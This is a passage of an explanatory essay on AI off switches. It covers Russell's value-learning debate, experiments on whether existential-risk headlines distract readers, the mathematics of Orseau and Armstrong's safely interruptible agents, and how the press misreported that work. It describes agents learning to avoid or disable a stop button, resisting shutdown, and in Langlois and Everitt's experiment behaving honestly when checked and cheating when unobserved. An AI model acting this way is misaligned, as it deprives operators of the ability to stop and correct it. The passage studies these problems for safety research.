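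He also took a deeper argument from the sociologist Harry Collins. Every community knows things it cannot fully write down, such as how to greet someone or write a love letter, and a machine gets any apparent knowledge of them from the people around it. A Japanese robot that cares for the elderly behaves acceptably only because its programmers understand Japanese society. Russell hoped that machines could learn values by observing people and studying their books and films. Elkus thought this merely hid the choice of values, because somebody would still decide which people and films to use, and he asked what gave "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientists such as Russell" the right.

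Matt Scherer, who wrote a blog about law and AI, thought the essay was full of straw men but criticised it less harshly than Conn did. In the Future of Life Institute's *Too smart for our own good?*, he granted that the people at AI safety meetings did not represent humanity as a whole. Researchers, technology companies and legal scholars mostly held separate conferences, but largely the same kind of person attended all of them. Religious believers, for instance, were mostly absent, and many of them would reject the idea that a machine should maximise total welfare.

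Russell quoted Elkus's line about white male scientists and called the idea behind it the "most common misunderstanding" of his work. He used "value" to mean roughly what economists call utility, or how much a person wants something, "from pizza to paradise", and did not want to install anybody's morality. A machine would learn to predict what each person wants and could keep a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. He noted that Facebook already maintained more than two billion profiles.

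Gardels published a further reply from Russell in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell wrote that if a decision affects only Chinese people, the machine will follow their preferences, and if it affects only Americans, it will follow theirs. If it affects both groups and their preferences conflict, there have to be trade-offs, whether the decision is made by an AI system, the United Nations, "Microsoft, or God".

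This answers the charge that Russell wanted to program machines with his own morality, but not Elkus's question, because a complete list of what everybody wants contains no rule for weighing one person against another. Russell's provisional rule in *Human Compatible* is to treat everyone equally, which he compares to early utilitarianism, so Elkus was not far wrong when he wrote that Russell assumed an "artificial utilitarian". Russell also wrote in 2016 that some people are "just plain evil" and that machines should not help them, which requires somebody to decide who those people are.

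Elkus did not discuss off switches, but the same difficulty arises with them. The off-switch game has one robot and one person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a second person only as a complication for future work. If two people own a robot and only one wants it to stop, the robot needs a rule for whose command to follow. News reports did not address this question either. The Christian Science Monitor, for example, wrote of ensuring that "humans will always stay in charge" without saying which humans.

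Still, this is a reason to add a question to the research rather than abandon it. People who agree on little else may all want a machine that stops when somebody with the authority tells it to. An agent that disables its own off switch takes the decision of whether to stop it away from all of them.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Bundy and Shadbolt assumed, as Lipton did, that people who worry about runaway machines will worry less about nearer problems. The charge became much more prominent after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, made it in the title of their 2023 article, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". The same year, the editors of Nature wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes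 and disputes. A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that writers like Bostrom and Tegmark make their subject easy to talk about because they tell "wonderful stories", but that the greatest risk might be something else.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on 10,800 people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across topics.

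The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about a threat to humanity changed these ratings, compared with reading nothing.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
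| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means the difference could easily be chance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of things they tested. The headlines made people take catastrophe more seriously, with no consistent sign that anyone took present harms less seriously as a result. In every group of the third experiment, participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe and AI as more capable of causing them.

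The only result that supports the critics is the 0.42-point drop in May, which disappeared in the larger experiment in June. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the June result is compatible with a real drop of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but not with one of 0.4.

This is fairly good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers worry less about other dangers. It is weaker evidence about the scarcity that Bundy and Lipton had in mind. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could worry about all of them, while an editor has one front page and a government has limited time for legislation. They also gave their ratings after reading five headlines, not after years of them. The experiments did not address a further complaint, which Hoes and Gilardi trace to Hanna and Bender, that talk of future catastrophe suits the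 interests of technology companies.

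## What the 2016 paper on interruptible agents proved

The June 2016 headlines about a "kill switch" referred to Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a ten-page mathematical paper with no experiments. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence had accepted it on 6 May, according to Oxford's archive record. In the paper's starting scenario, an operator has written a correct reward function and the agent is learning its task by trial and error, but the operator occasionally has to step in. Orseau and Armstrong asked how the operator can do this without teaching the agent something unintended.

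### A robot that learns to stay indoors

The paper's example is a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside or go out and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the robot earns 1 for carrying and 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to hurry out, shut the robot down and bring it back inside, and the robot earns nothing. A trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6, so a robot that learns from this experience stays inside and sorts.

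The reward function was correct, and the person had a good reason to fetch the robot, but from the two together the robot learned to neglect the more important job. Nobody was in danger, and the robot never touched its off switch.

Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's records would fix the problem in this warehouse, since only the dry trips would remain, but it can fail elsewhere. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post that Orseau and Armstrong cite, gives a counterexample. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that route B is worth 1/2. Route A is worth 1/3 on average, because some runs earn 2/3 but others end badly, in a place where people always interrupt. If engineers delete the interrupted runs, route A appears to be worth 2/3, so the agent switches to it and people have to interrupt more often.

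Armstrong's older method, utility indifference, adjusted the agent's score to make up for an interruption. In the 2016 paper, he and Orseau kept the rewards the same and redefined what counts as an interruption.

### Interruptions as forced actions

To the warehouse robot, the rescue looks like a fact about the world: half the time, going outside leads to being back inside with nothing. Orseau and Armstrong proposed that an interruption should take over the agent's choice of action instead. The world stays as it was, and for a while the agent simply follows a different policy, as if it had decided to. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

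- $I(h)$, a rule for when to interrupt, given the history $h$ of what the agent has done and observed. It might equal 1 when an operator sends a signal by remote control, or when sensors detect that the robot is at the edge of a cliff.
- $\theta_t$, the probability that an interruption called for at step $t$ takes effect.
- $\pi^{INT}$, the policy that takes over, such as stopping all movement or backing away from the cliff.

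If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, which they call the base policy, the probability that it takes action $a$ becomes

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{INT}(a \mid h) + (1-\theta_t I(h))\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

$\theta$ limits how likely the agent is to comply once someone has pressed the button. Orseau and Armstrong warn against reading it as how often people press the button. Both $\theta$ and $I$ are part of the agent's program. Orseau and Armstrong also intended the agent to respond only in the ways its designers had specified, not to let anyone stop it at any time.

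The scheme does not cover a person pulling out the plug or carrying the robot indoors. Those actions change the robot's surroundings, and it can learn from that change as it would from any other. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), who tested the idea in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, also noted that the method relies on overriding the agent's action instead of holding the agent in place. The warehouse robot would benefit only if the rain signal made it stop or drive back inside by itself.

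### What counts as safe

Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change what it learns to do in the long run. According to MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), such an agent should act "just as though it will never experience any further interruptions", no matter how many it has already had.

The formal definition compares two futures. Suppose the agent has learned for $t$ steps while people interrupted it, and that from now on nobody will. In one future it carries on with its base policy. In the other, the best possible policy for that environment takes over from the same point. The agent is safely interruptible if the difference in expected reward shrinks to nothing as training goes on:

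$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{*}_t - V^{\pi}_t\right] = 0$$

Here $V^{*}_t$ is the value of the best policy and $V^{\pi}_t$ is the value of the agent's policy. This has to hold for every rule about when to interrupt and every policy that might take over, with some schedule on which $\theta_t$ rises to 1. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the difference, averaged over time, goes to zero.

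Orseau and Armstrong used an environment with two states to show that an agent can fail this test because it is good at earning rewards. In state 1, action *b* earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there. Action *a* earns 1 and leads to state 2, where *a* earns 1 again. But in state 2 an interruption forces the agent to take *b*, which earns nothing there. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5, so a reward loses half its value with each step of delay.

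| What the agent does from state 1 | Interruptions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses *a* | None | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 |
| Always chooses *a* | At least half take effect | Less than 1.75 |
| Always chooses *b* | None, because it never reaches state 2 | 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8 |

The figure of 1.75 is a high estimate. It includes 1 for the first step, at most 0.25 for the second (a 50% chance of earning 1, counted at half value), and 0.5 for all later steps, which assumes that the interruptions stop after the second step.

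An agent that takes interruptions into account chooses *b* forever, because 1.8 is more than 1.75. It never enters state 2, so nobody interrupts it again. But it could have got 2 in a future without interruptions, and because it stays 0.2 short of that however long it trains, it fails even the weaker version of the definition.

A safely interruptible agent keeps choosing *a*, although this earns it less than *b* would while the interruptions continue. Orseau and Armstrong deliberately gave up some reward by making the agent act on a false assumption about its future. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, placed the 2016 paper in a family of methods that make an agent indifferent to some feature of its world. One aim of such methods is "effective disbelief", in which an agent acts as if an event could never happen. Someone who acted as if a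 coin could never land heads would bet on tails at any odds. A safely interruptible agent acts in much the same way, as if its next interruption will never come.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

The problem doesn't arise if a robot has finished learning. Engineers can train it without interruptions and add the interruption scheme afterwards, because interruptions can't change a fixed policy. Orseau and Armstrong studied agents that keep learning while people interrupt them.

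They examined two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and adjust one entry after each step. When the agent has earned a reward $r$ and arrived in a new state $s'$, Q-learning makes this update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Sarsa's update is almost the same:

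$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the new state, whether or not the agent takes it, so it learns the value of the best behaviour. This is called off-policy learning. Sarsa is on-policy because it uses the value of the action $a'$ that the agent takes next, and so learns the value of the behaviour the agent follows.

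Suppose the warehouse robot already knows that, once outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. It values going outside at 1. It goes out, rain begins, and the signal forces it to shut down. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, Sarsa lowers the value of going outside to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If rain stops half the trips, the estimate drifts down to about 0.5 and the robot stays indoors. Q-learning keeps it at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, because the best action outside is still carrying a box. The robot may also learn from the rain that shutting down outside is worth 0, which is true and harmless.

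Sarsa needs one change. In Orseau and Armstrong's version, Safe Sarsa, $a'$ is an action drawn from the agent's base policy instead of the action that the interruption forced. After a rainy trip, the robot updates its table as though it had then acted as it normally would, so rain no longer lowers the value of going out.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proved that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are both safely interruptible if certain conditions hold. There must be finitely many states, the rewards must be bounded, and the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The proof therefore doesn't cover the irreversible accidents that most people would want a kill switch for.

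An engineer can easily break these conditions without noticing. Richard Möhn trained Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa to balance a pole on a moving cart, and ended the attempt whenever the cart went more than one unit to the right. Under both algorithms, the cart stayed further left on average than it did without interruptions, by about 0.09 units for Q-learning and 0.06 for Sarsa. Anyone who expects Q-learning to be immune would have predicted a smaller shift for Q-learning than for Sarsa. But Möhn doubted his own measurements and was left with "more questions than answers". His experiment also didn't test the theorem, because he interrupted every time the cart crossed the limit, and did so by ending the attempt instead of forcing a different action.

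Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, later corrected a common explanation of the result, that off-policy algorithms are safe and on-policy ones are not. Safe Sarsa has an on-policy update rule but still ignores interruptions. An algorithm's response to interruptions depends on whether its estimates of the future use the actions the agent chose or the actions forced on it.

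They also extended the Q-learning result to anything that replaces an agent's chosen action with another, and found a drawback. An agent that ignores actions forced by a person will also ignore actions forced by damage. For example, if driving over rubble breaks a robot's steering, so that it often turns left when its policy chose right, Q-learning will not teach the robot to avoid rubble.

### An off switch that sometimes does nothing

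If people stop the robot at the door every time it tries to leave, it will never find out that carrying a box is worth 1. The proofs require the agent to explore, so it must ignore some interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong therefore kept $\theta$ below 1 and let it rise towards 1 as the agent learns.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proved that two schedules for raising $\theta$, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption, work for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, provided that the agent's random exploration also falls to zero slowly enough. In the first, $\theta = 1 - c'/\log t$, where $t$ counts all the steps so far. In the second, $\theta = 1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts the agent's visits to its present state. The constant $c'$ must be above 0 and at most 1. The table shows what share of interruptions the agent would ignore.

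| Schedule for $\theta$ | When the count is 1,000 | When the count is 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 - 1/\log t$ | 14% | 7% |
| $1 - 0.1/\log t$ | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ | 3% | 0.1% |

On the first schedule, the agent would need more than $10^{43}$ steps before it ignored fewer than 1% of interruptions. The square-root schedule improves much faster, but it restarts in each new state. With a constant of 1, the agent ignores every interruption on its first visit to a state, when the situation is unfamiliar and an operator may most want the switch to work. With a smaller constant, the agent obeys more interruptions but takes longer to learn about the states where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether $\theta$ could rise faster without losing the guarantees.

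An occasional ignored signal may not matter much for a robot carrying boxes in the rain, but a switch that fails one time in fourteen after a million steps is a poor way to stop a machine that is about to injure somebody. Engineers could add an ordinary power switch that always works, but the theorems would not cover what the agent learned from it.

The meaning of "interruptibility" has since moved closer to an ordinary off switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word to mean that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It recommends building those mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning. In the 2016 paper, the mechanism is inside the agent's program, and the theorems concern what the agent learns.

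A safely interruptible agent also doesn't fit the picture of a rogue machine, because it is meant to learn nothing from an interruption, including that it was doing something wrong. That is sensible if the reward function is correct, as Orseau and Armstrong assumed. If the reward function is wrong, the agent returns to its harmful behaviour as soon as the interruption ends, and the operator has to keep stopping it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the opposite approach a few months later, with a robot that treats a press of the switch as evidence about what the person wants.

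### An ideal agent that does not resist

Because a table of values for a small warehouse has little to do with superintelligence, Orseau and Armstrong also considered an agent that could learn to act well in an enormous range of worlds, though no computer could run it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* takes the design of its agent from Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). The agent has a list of every deterministic world that a computer program could generate. It picks the first one that fits everything it has observed, works out the best plan for that world and follows it. It occasionally acts at random for a while, which gives it a chance to discover that it has picked the wrong world.

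Lattimore and Hutter gave a short proof that an agent which eventually does well in all these worlds can't be computable. If it were, somebody could write a world that runs the agent's own program to predict its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1, the maximum, for any other. The agent would never get any reward. They also proved that, with the usual ways of discounting, even an uncomputable agent can do well only on average, because it has to keep exploring and so keeps making mistakes, though ever more rarely.

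"Doing well" here means doing well compared with the best possible from wherever the agent has ended up, as in the definition of safe interruptibility. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because nothing could do better from there. They thought this was probably unavoidable for any agent that has to learn about a world where some mistakes are permanent.

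The original agent explored so seldom that $\theta$ would have had to rise as slowly as $1 - 1/\log(\log t)$. Armstrong (2016) had listed such a schedule that March in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*. Under it, the agent still ignores 38% of interruptions at step one million, and Orseau and Armstrong call it "unsatisfyingly slow" in the finished paper. They made the agent explore more often, which let them use $1 - 1/\log(t+1)$ and reduced the share of interruptions ignored at that step to about 7%. They then proved that the agent is safely interruptible in the weaker, average sense. Its exploration becomes rare enough that it loses no reward on average, but it still gets infinitely many uninterrupted stretches of exploration, long enough to rule out any wrong hypothesis about the world that keeps making it lose reward.

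"Safely Interruptible Agents" offered this result as a counterexample to the concern, which it attributed to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. The result does disprove the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent must resist, but Omohundro and Bostrom had made a weaker claim that allowed for exceptions.

The agent doesn't resist interruption because its plans never include the possibility that something will override its next action. The worlds on its list describe only its surroundings, while the interruptions happen inside the agent. Similarly, the robot vacuum cleaner would have no reason to hide under the bed if its calculation left out the chance of being switched off. The theorem shows that an excellent planner could have this blind spot, but not that a real machine would keep it once it was able to study its own program, which is also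 part of the world.

### Where the results stop

Orseau and Armstrong wrote that they did not know whether every learning algorithm could easily be made safe. They gave the example of policy search, in which the algorithm adjusts its policy directly towards whatever earns more reward, instead of working out the value of each action. Armstrong had written more optimistically in March that it is generally not too hard to find a method that suits a particular agent.

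Langlois and Everitt proved that black-box policy search, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that score best, does adapt to interruptions. In their experiment, an agent could do a job in simulation or in reality. Doing it honestly gave a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function added 1 in either place. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first tested its policy in the simulation. If the agent cheated there, the supervisor forced it to abort the real job, with a penalty of 3.

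Q-learning and the safe version of Sarsa chose reality and tried to cheat, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Ordinary Sarsa stayed in the simulation, where nobody checked, and cheated for 1 point. An evolution strategy, which is a policy-search method, earned the most reward by behaving honestly in the simulation and cheating in reality. Each algorithm's result was the same in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt wrote that the agents that kept getting caught were arguably the best ones to have, because they made the flaw in the reward function obvious.

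This limit has become more important since 2016 because companies now commonly use policy-gradient methods, a kind of policy search, to train language models with rewards. Leike and colleagues classed policy gradient as not safely interruptible, though they thought a simple modification could sometimes fix this.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried a different remedy on agents of this kind in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their agents collect coins in a small grid and can press a button that delays their shutdown. The reward falls if an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so it learns to choose at random between a short run and a long one, and to collect what it can in either. On new examples, a language model trained this way scored 0.96 out of 1 for indifference between the two lengths. This is early evidence, because the model only answered multiple-choice questions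 about a grid.

Interruptions that an agent knows about in advance are a separate problem. Orseau and Armstrong imagined an operator who switches a robot off for an hour at two o'clock every night. The robot should not resist, but it should finish what it is doing or put down its box before then. An agent that acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again has no reason to prepare. They thought scheduled interruptions might need "a completely different solution".

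Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, blamed "uninformed media coverage" for the belief that the 2016 paper had solved the general problem of AI systems that prevent people from switching them off. "Corrigibility", which he co-wrote, had left that problem unsolved. He wrote that the new method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does nothing about a system that works out in advance that it must keep running to reach its goal. A system that understood its own program would also have no reason to keep the interruptibility code.

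Yudkowsky's account fits Q-learning and Sarsa better than it fits the ideal agent, which plans ahead and still doesn't resist interruption. Unlike a language model, though, the ideal agent can't represent its own interruption. A language model learns about off switches, and about machines that resist them, from its training text before anyone interrupts it.

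## How the interruptibility paper was reported

The coverage that Yudkowsky complained about began almost as soon as the paper was online. MIRI announced the paper on 1 June 2016, Business Insider had published a story by 3 June, and within about a week technology sites, magazines and the BBC had covered it too. Many reporters relied on the same few sentences of the paper, and several relied on one another's stories.

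### From "big red button" to "kill switch"

Orseau and Armstrong chose the words "big red button" themselves. They wrote in their abstract that a human operator may occasionally need to press one to stop a harmful sequence of actions, and that an agent might learn to avoid this "by disabling the red button". They mention the button in only one other place, a remark on the probability that the agent obeys, where they add that "a special digitally signed message" would also work.

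*Safely Interruptible Agents* does not use the phrase "kill switch". Neither does MIRI's announcement or the Future of Humanity Institute's press release, which refers to an emergency "off" mechanism. The phrase is also missing from an early news report, Business Insider India's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* (2016), dated 3 June. Engadget cited Business Insider as its source and put "kill switch" in the headline. DFRobot, a seller of robot parts, reposted Engadget's story on 6 June as *Google is Working on a Kill Switch to Prevent an AI Uprising* (2016). TechRadar then cited Engadget, as did the Philippine site Inquirer.net in *Google works to prevent machine insubordination*.

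Engadget may not have been the first to use the phrase "kill switch". The hardware site HotHardware wrote of "a proverbial kill switch" in *Google's DeepMind Is Developing An AI Kill Switch*, which was out by 5 June and credits no other outlet. KitGuru's *Google DeepMind wants a kill switch for AI* cites Wired, and The Week's *This is how scientists are working to prevent a robot rebellion* cites the BBC. Several people may have come up with the phrase independently, since it is an everyday name for the emergency cut-off on a treadmill or a motorboat. Futurism's *Judgment Day* quotes the abstract on the button and then adds, "In other words, we need a 'kill-switch.'" Myers, writing later for the World Economic Forum, credited the phrase to no one in particular, calling the button a kill switch "as it's been termed".

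The two phrases suggest slightly different things. "Kill" sounds final, whereas the paper is about agents that people interrupt repeatedly and that resume work each time. A switch that does what the headlines described came a decade later. Salesforce's MuleSoft now has a product called "Agent Kill Switch", which stops an AI agent by blocking the credentials it needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

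Reporters did not always acknowledge their borrowing. Orseau and Armstrong had written that interruptibility could help people take control of a robot "that is misbehaving and may lead to irreversible consequences". Futurism and Gizmodo Australia both quoted this with an unnecessary "[that]" in place of "and", and both introduced it with the words "in case human operators need to". One reporter evidently worked from the other's report, or both worked from a third text. A reader who saw the same claim on four sites may therefore have seen only one reporter's reading of the paper.

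### Headlines and the text under them

Business Insider India's headline described a finished device that can "interrupt artificial intelligence and stop it from causing harm". The article itself gave a roughly accurate account of what Orseau and Armstrong had proved. It described a study and a "framework", explained that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs a modification, and quoted their admission that it is "unclear if all algorithms can be easily made safely interruptible".

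The reporter made two small mistakes. The paper has only two authors, but the reporter credited it to Orseau, Armstrong "and several others". They had written that an agent should not learn to prevent or seek interruptions, which the reporter changed to "prevent, or seek to prevent", leaving out agents that get themselves interrupted on purpose. A later sentence corrects this. The rest of the story is about Google's secretive AI ethics board and Bostrom's views on superintelligence, neither of which has much to do with Q-learning. Li's shorter story for the site 9to5Google, *Google DeepMind has developed a ‘big red button’ to stop AIs*, cited Business Insider and repeated the pattern, with "has developed" in the headline, and Q-learning and the unanswered question about other algorithms in the text.

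Engadget's story is jokier but has the same split. It opens with a "robocalypse" and Skynet, the computer that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. It then describes the warehouse robot, explains that frequently rescuing it from the rain changes its task, and mentions that the method might not work for policy search. The story treats that limitation as a matter of time, saying there was "still a ways to go" before every machine could have its kill switch.

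The warehouse robot also appeared in IBTimes UK's *Google working on emergency killswitch for rouge AI systems*, whose reporter quoted the example at length. Orseau and Armstrong had written that it rains as often as it doesn't "in this country", and the reporter inserted "[the UK]". Gizmodo's reporter joked that a robot's irreversible consequences would include "killing all humans", but wrote in the next sentence that the paper "doesn't get nearly so apocalyptic" and is about simpler cases, such as robots in a factory. Because the correction came immediately, the joke probably misled no one.

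Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published the fullest explanation of any of these outlets. Its reporter began by saying that AI does not need to be murderous or superintelligent to be dangerous, then explained reward functions, the warehouse example, corrigibility and the idea of forcing a different policy on the agent. But the reporter overstated the result by concluding that a safely interruptible AI "can always be shut down, no matter what".

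The interruptibility paper can't guarantee that the button will always work, because its proofs require the agent to ignore some interruptions while it is still learning. The reporter seems to have assumed that if a machine never learns to resist the button, the button must always work. But a machine can be indifferent to its button and still fail to stop when somebody presses it.

In TechCentral.ie's *Google DeepMind’s kill switch research may ease AI fears* (2016), Sharon Gaudin of the IDG News Service wrote about public anxiety and quoted an industry analyst, Jeff Kagan, who said that nobody had to worry yet about AI taking over. Anthony Cuthbertson opened a report for Newsweek with what Bostrom and Musk had said about human extinction, and wrote that the paper's methods "could one day save the world". Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I*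 called the button the study's "conclusion", but also explained how the interruption policy works.

The table compares eleven reports. "Learning" means the reporter told readers a machine might learn to avoid or defeat interruptions, and "reason" means an explanation involving the agent's rewards.

| Report | Date in 2016 | Headline or main claim | What was said to exist | Kind of machine | Learning | Limits |
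|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Insider India | 3 June | Google "has developed a 'big red button'" | Device in the headline, study in the text | Self-learning machines | Yes, no reason | Unclear for some algorithms |
| HotHardware | By 5 June | A kill switch "To Prevent A Skynet Apocalypse" | Project | Superintelligent agents | Yes, reason garbled | None |
| Engadget, as reposted by DFRobot | By 6 June | "Working on a Kill Switch to Prevent an AI Uprising" | Project | Skynet, then a warehouse robot | Yes, with reason | Policy search |
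| TechRadar | June | "Building a 'kill switch' for dangerous AI" | Project | Superintelligent systems | Only that it might want to disable the button | Scheduled interruptions |
| Futurism | June | "Making A 'Kill-Switch' for AI" | Project | AI that "wants to harm humanity" | Yes, no reason | None |
| Gizmodo Australia | June | Methods for building a button into AI | Methods | Factory robots | Yes, no reason | None |
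| Motherboard | June | AI that "can always be shut down" | Framework with proofs | Any machine that learns from rewards | Yes, with reason | None |
| Popular Science | June | "Considers Making A 'Big Red Button'" | Proposal | AI gone rogue | No | Works only in "very specific scenarios" |
| Newsweek | June | Could "save the world" | Proposal | Superintelligence | No | None |
| TechCentral.ie | 8 June | Kill switch research "may ease AI fears" | Project | Robots and other AI systems | Yes, reason cut | None |
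| Myers, for the World Economic Forum | June | "Building a 'kill switch'" | Project | Machines that "go rogue" | Yes, with reason | None |

The press reported the central idea better than its headlines suggest. Eight of the eleven reporters told readers that a machine might learn to avoid being stopped, though only three adequately explained why. Four mentioned some limit, but none said that the agent has to ignore some interruptions while it learns, which readers would surely want to know about a kill switch. Orseau and Armstrong explained this in words as well as symbols on the second page.

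### A proof became a product

According to the headlines, Google had developed or was building something. In *Google Building "Big Red Button" to Prevent Skynet*, Allen wrote that DeepMind "has announced plans" for an off switch. ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* noted that the company had not said when the button would need pushing.

Orseau and Armstrong had written definitions and proofs, so there was no product to launch. One of their main results is that Q-learning, a standard textbook algorithm, already has the property they wanted. The only thing left to develop for that algorithm was the interruption scheme, which amounts to one line of mathematics.

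Reporters had some reason to think the paper described a product. Its conclusion begins by proposing "a framework to allow a human operator" to interrupt an agent safely, and "framework" can mean a piece of software as easily as a set of definitions. Most of the headlines also credit Google or DeepMind alone, although Armstrong, one of the two authors, worked at Oxford and was affiliated with MIRI. Naming Google made the product reading more natural, because people expect a technology company's inventions to go on sale.

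Some readers certainly pictured hardware. When the discussion site Slashdot passed on HotHardware's story as *Google Is Developing an AI Kill Switch*, one of the highly rated replies told Google that the device it wanted is "called the breaker box". Another reader was astonished that anyone would want a switch "made of SOFTWARE". Others objected that a program with internet access could rent computing power elsewhere and copy itself there. They were debating whether a switch could work, while the paper assumes that it does and examines what the machine learns from its use. The person who submitted the story had even mentioned, on the same page, that agents might learn to disable the switch. These commenters were showing off to one another on a site that loves jokes, so they are poor evidence of what the public believed, but they show how easily the phrase "kill switch" drew attention away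 from learning.

### A training bias became a rebellion

The robot in the paper stays indoors and sorts boxes because too many of its trips outside ended in the rain. Press reports wrote instead of an uprising, a rebellion, an apocalypse and, on Inquirer.net, "murderous mechanical constructs". ShortList's *Google is developing a 'kill switch' for rogue robots* (2016) reported that the DeepMind team was so concerned about machines taking over the world that it was adding a stop button.

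The connection with superintelligence came from the researchers rather than the reporters. Orseau and Armstrong made it in their introduction, where they presented their ideal agent as a counterexample to fears about superintelligence. MIRI went further in its announcement and explained what corrigibility is for in "superintelligent AI systems". HotHardware's reporter, who wrote about keeping control of superintelligent agents, therefore gave a fair account of why some people cared about the research, though not of the algorithms it covered. The reporter's closing advice, to develop a machine "that doesn't mind being shut down", is as good a short description of the goal as any in the coverage.

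Press reports added malice and urgency. Futurism's story opens with the question of how to stop an AI "that wants to harm humanity". Its reporter also pointed out that DeepMind calls its systems agents, which is also what the villains of *The Matrix* are called. If the agents in the paper cause harm, they do so because the harmful actions earn reward.

Three reports made a less obvious mistake about timing, presenting the method as something to use after a machine starts to resist. IBTimes UK described a fail-safe for shutting down a machine "that learnt to ignore commands", and Popular Science a way around "a robot that won't listen to commands from humans anymore". Gaudin wrote that if a machine could override its off button, people would need "another way to gain the upper hand". The method has to be in place beforehand, because its purpose is to keep the agent from learning to resist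 at all. The theorems don't help if a robot has already learned to disable the button. This mistake probably misled readers more than any mention of Skynet, which most people can recognise as a joke.

Reporters' edits to the abstract made the coverage worse. According to the abstract, an agent may avoid interruptions if it "expects to receive rewards from this sequence", meaning the harmful behaviour that the operator wants to stop. HotHardware's reporter inserted "[button press]" after "sequence", so the agent now learns to avoid the button because it expects a reward when the button is pressed, which makes no sense. Gaudin replaced the clause about rewards with an ellipsis, which removed the machine's reason for avoiding interruptions and left readers to supply one from the films she listed.

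Cuthbertson quoted the paper accurately in Newsweek but changed the order of its sentences. The abstract's sentence about the big red button begins "If such an agent is operating", where "such an agent" means an ordinary learning machine that will not always behave optimally. Cuthbertson placed this sentence directly after one from the paper's conclusion about a misbehaving robot and irreversible consequences, so "such an agent" seems to mean that robot.

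### A correct reward became the machine's own

TechRadar's reporter correctly put rewards "at the heart of the issue", but then said that as AI gets cleverer "it may develop its own rewards that we haven't anticipated". The paper starts from almost the opposite assumption, that the operator has written a correct reward function. Its warehouse robot goes wrong even though its rewards stay the same.

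The mistake probably began with the paper's first paragraph, which is about a different problem. Orseau and Armstrong wrote there that agents may find "unpredictable and undesirable shortcuts to receive rewards", and gave the example of a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever so that it would never lose. They turned to their own question, which they called "related but different", only two paragraphs later. The Tetris program was still pursuing the reward its programmer had given it, though, because finding a shortcut to a reward doesn't create a new one.

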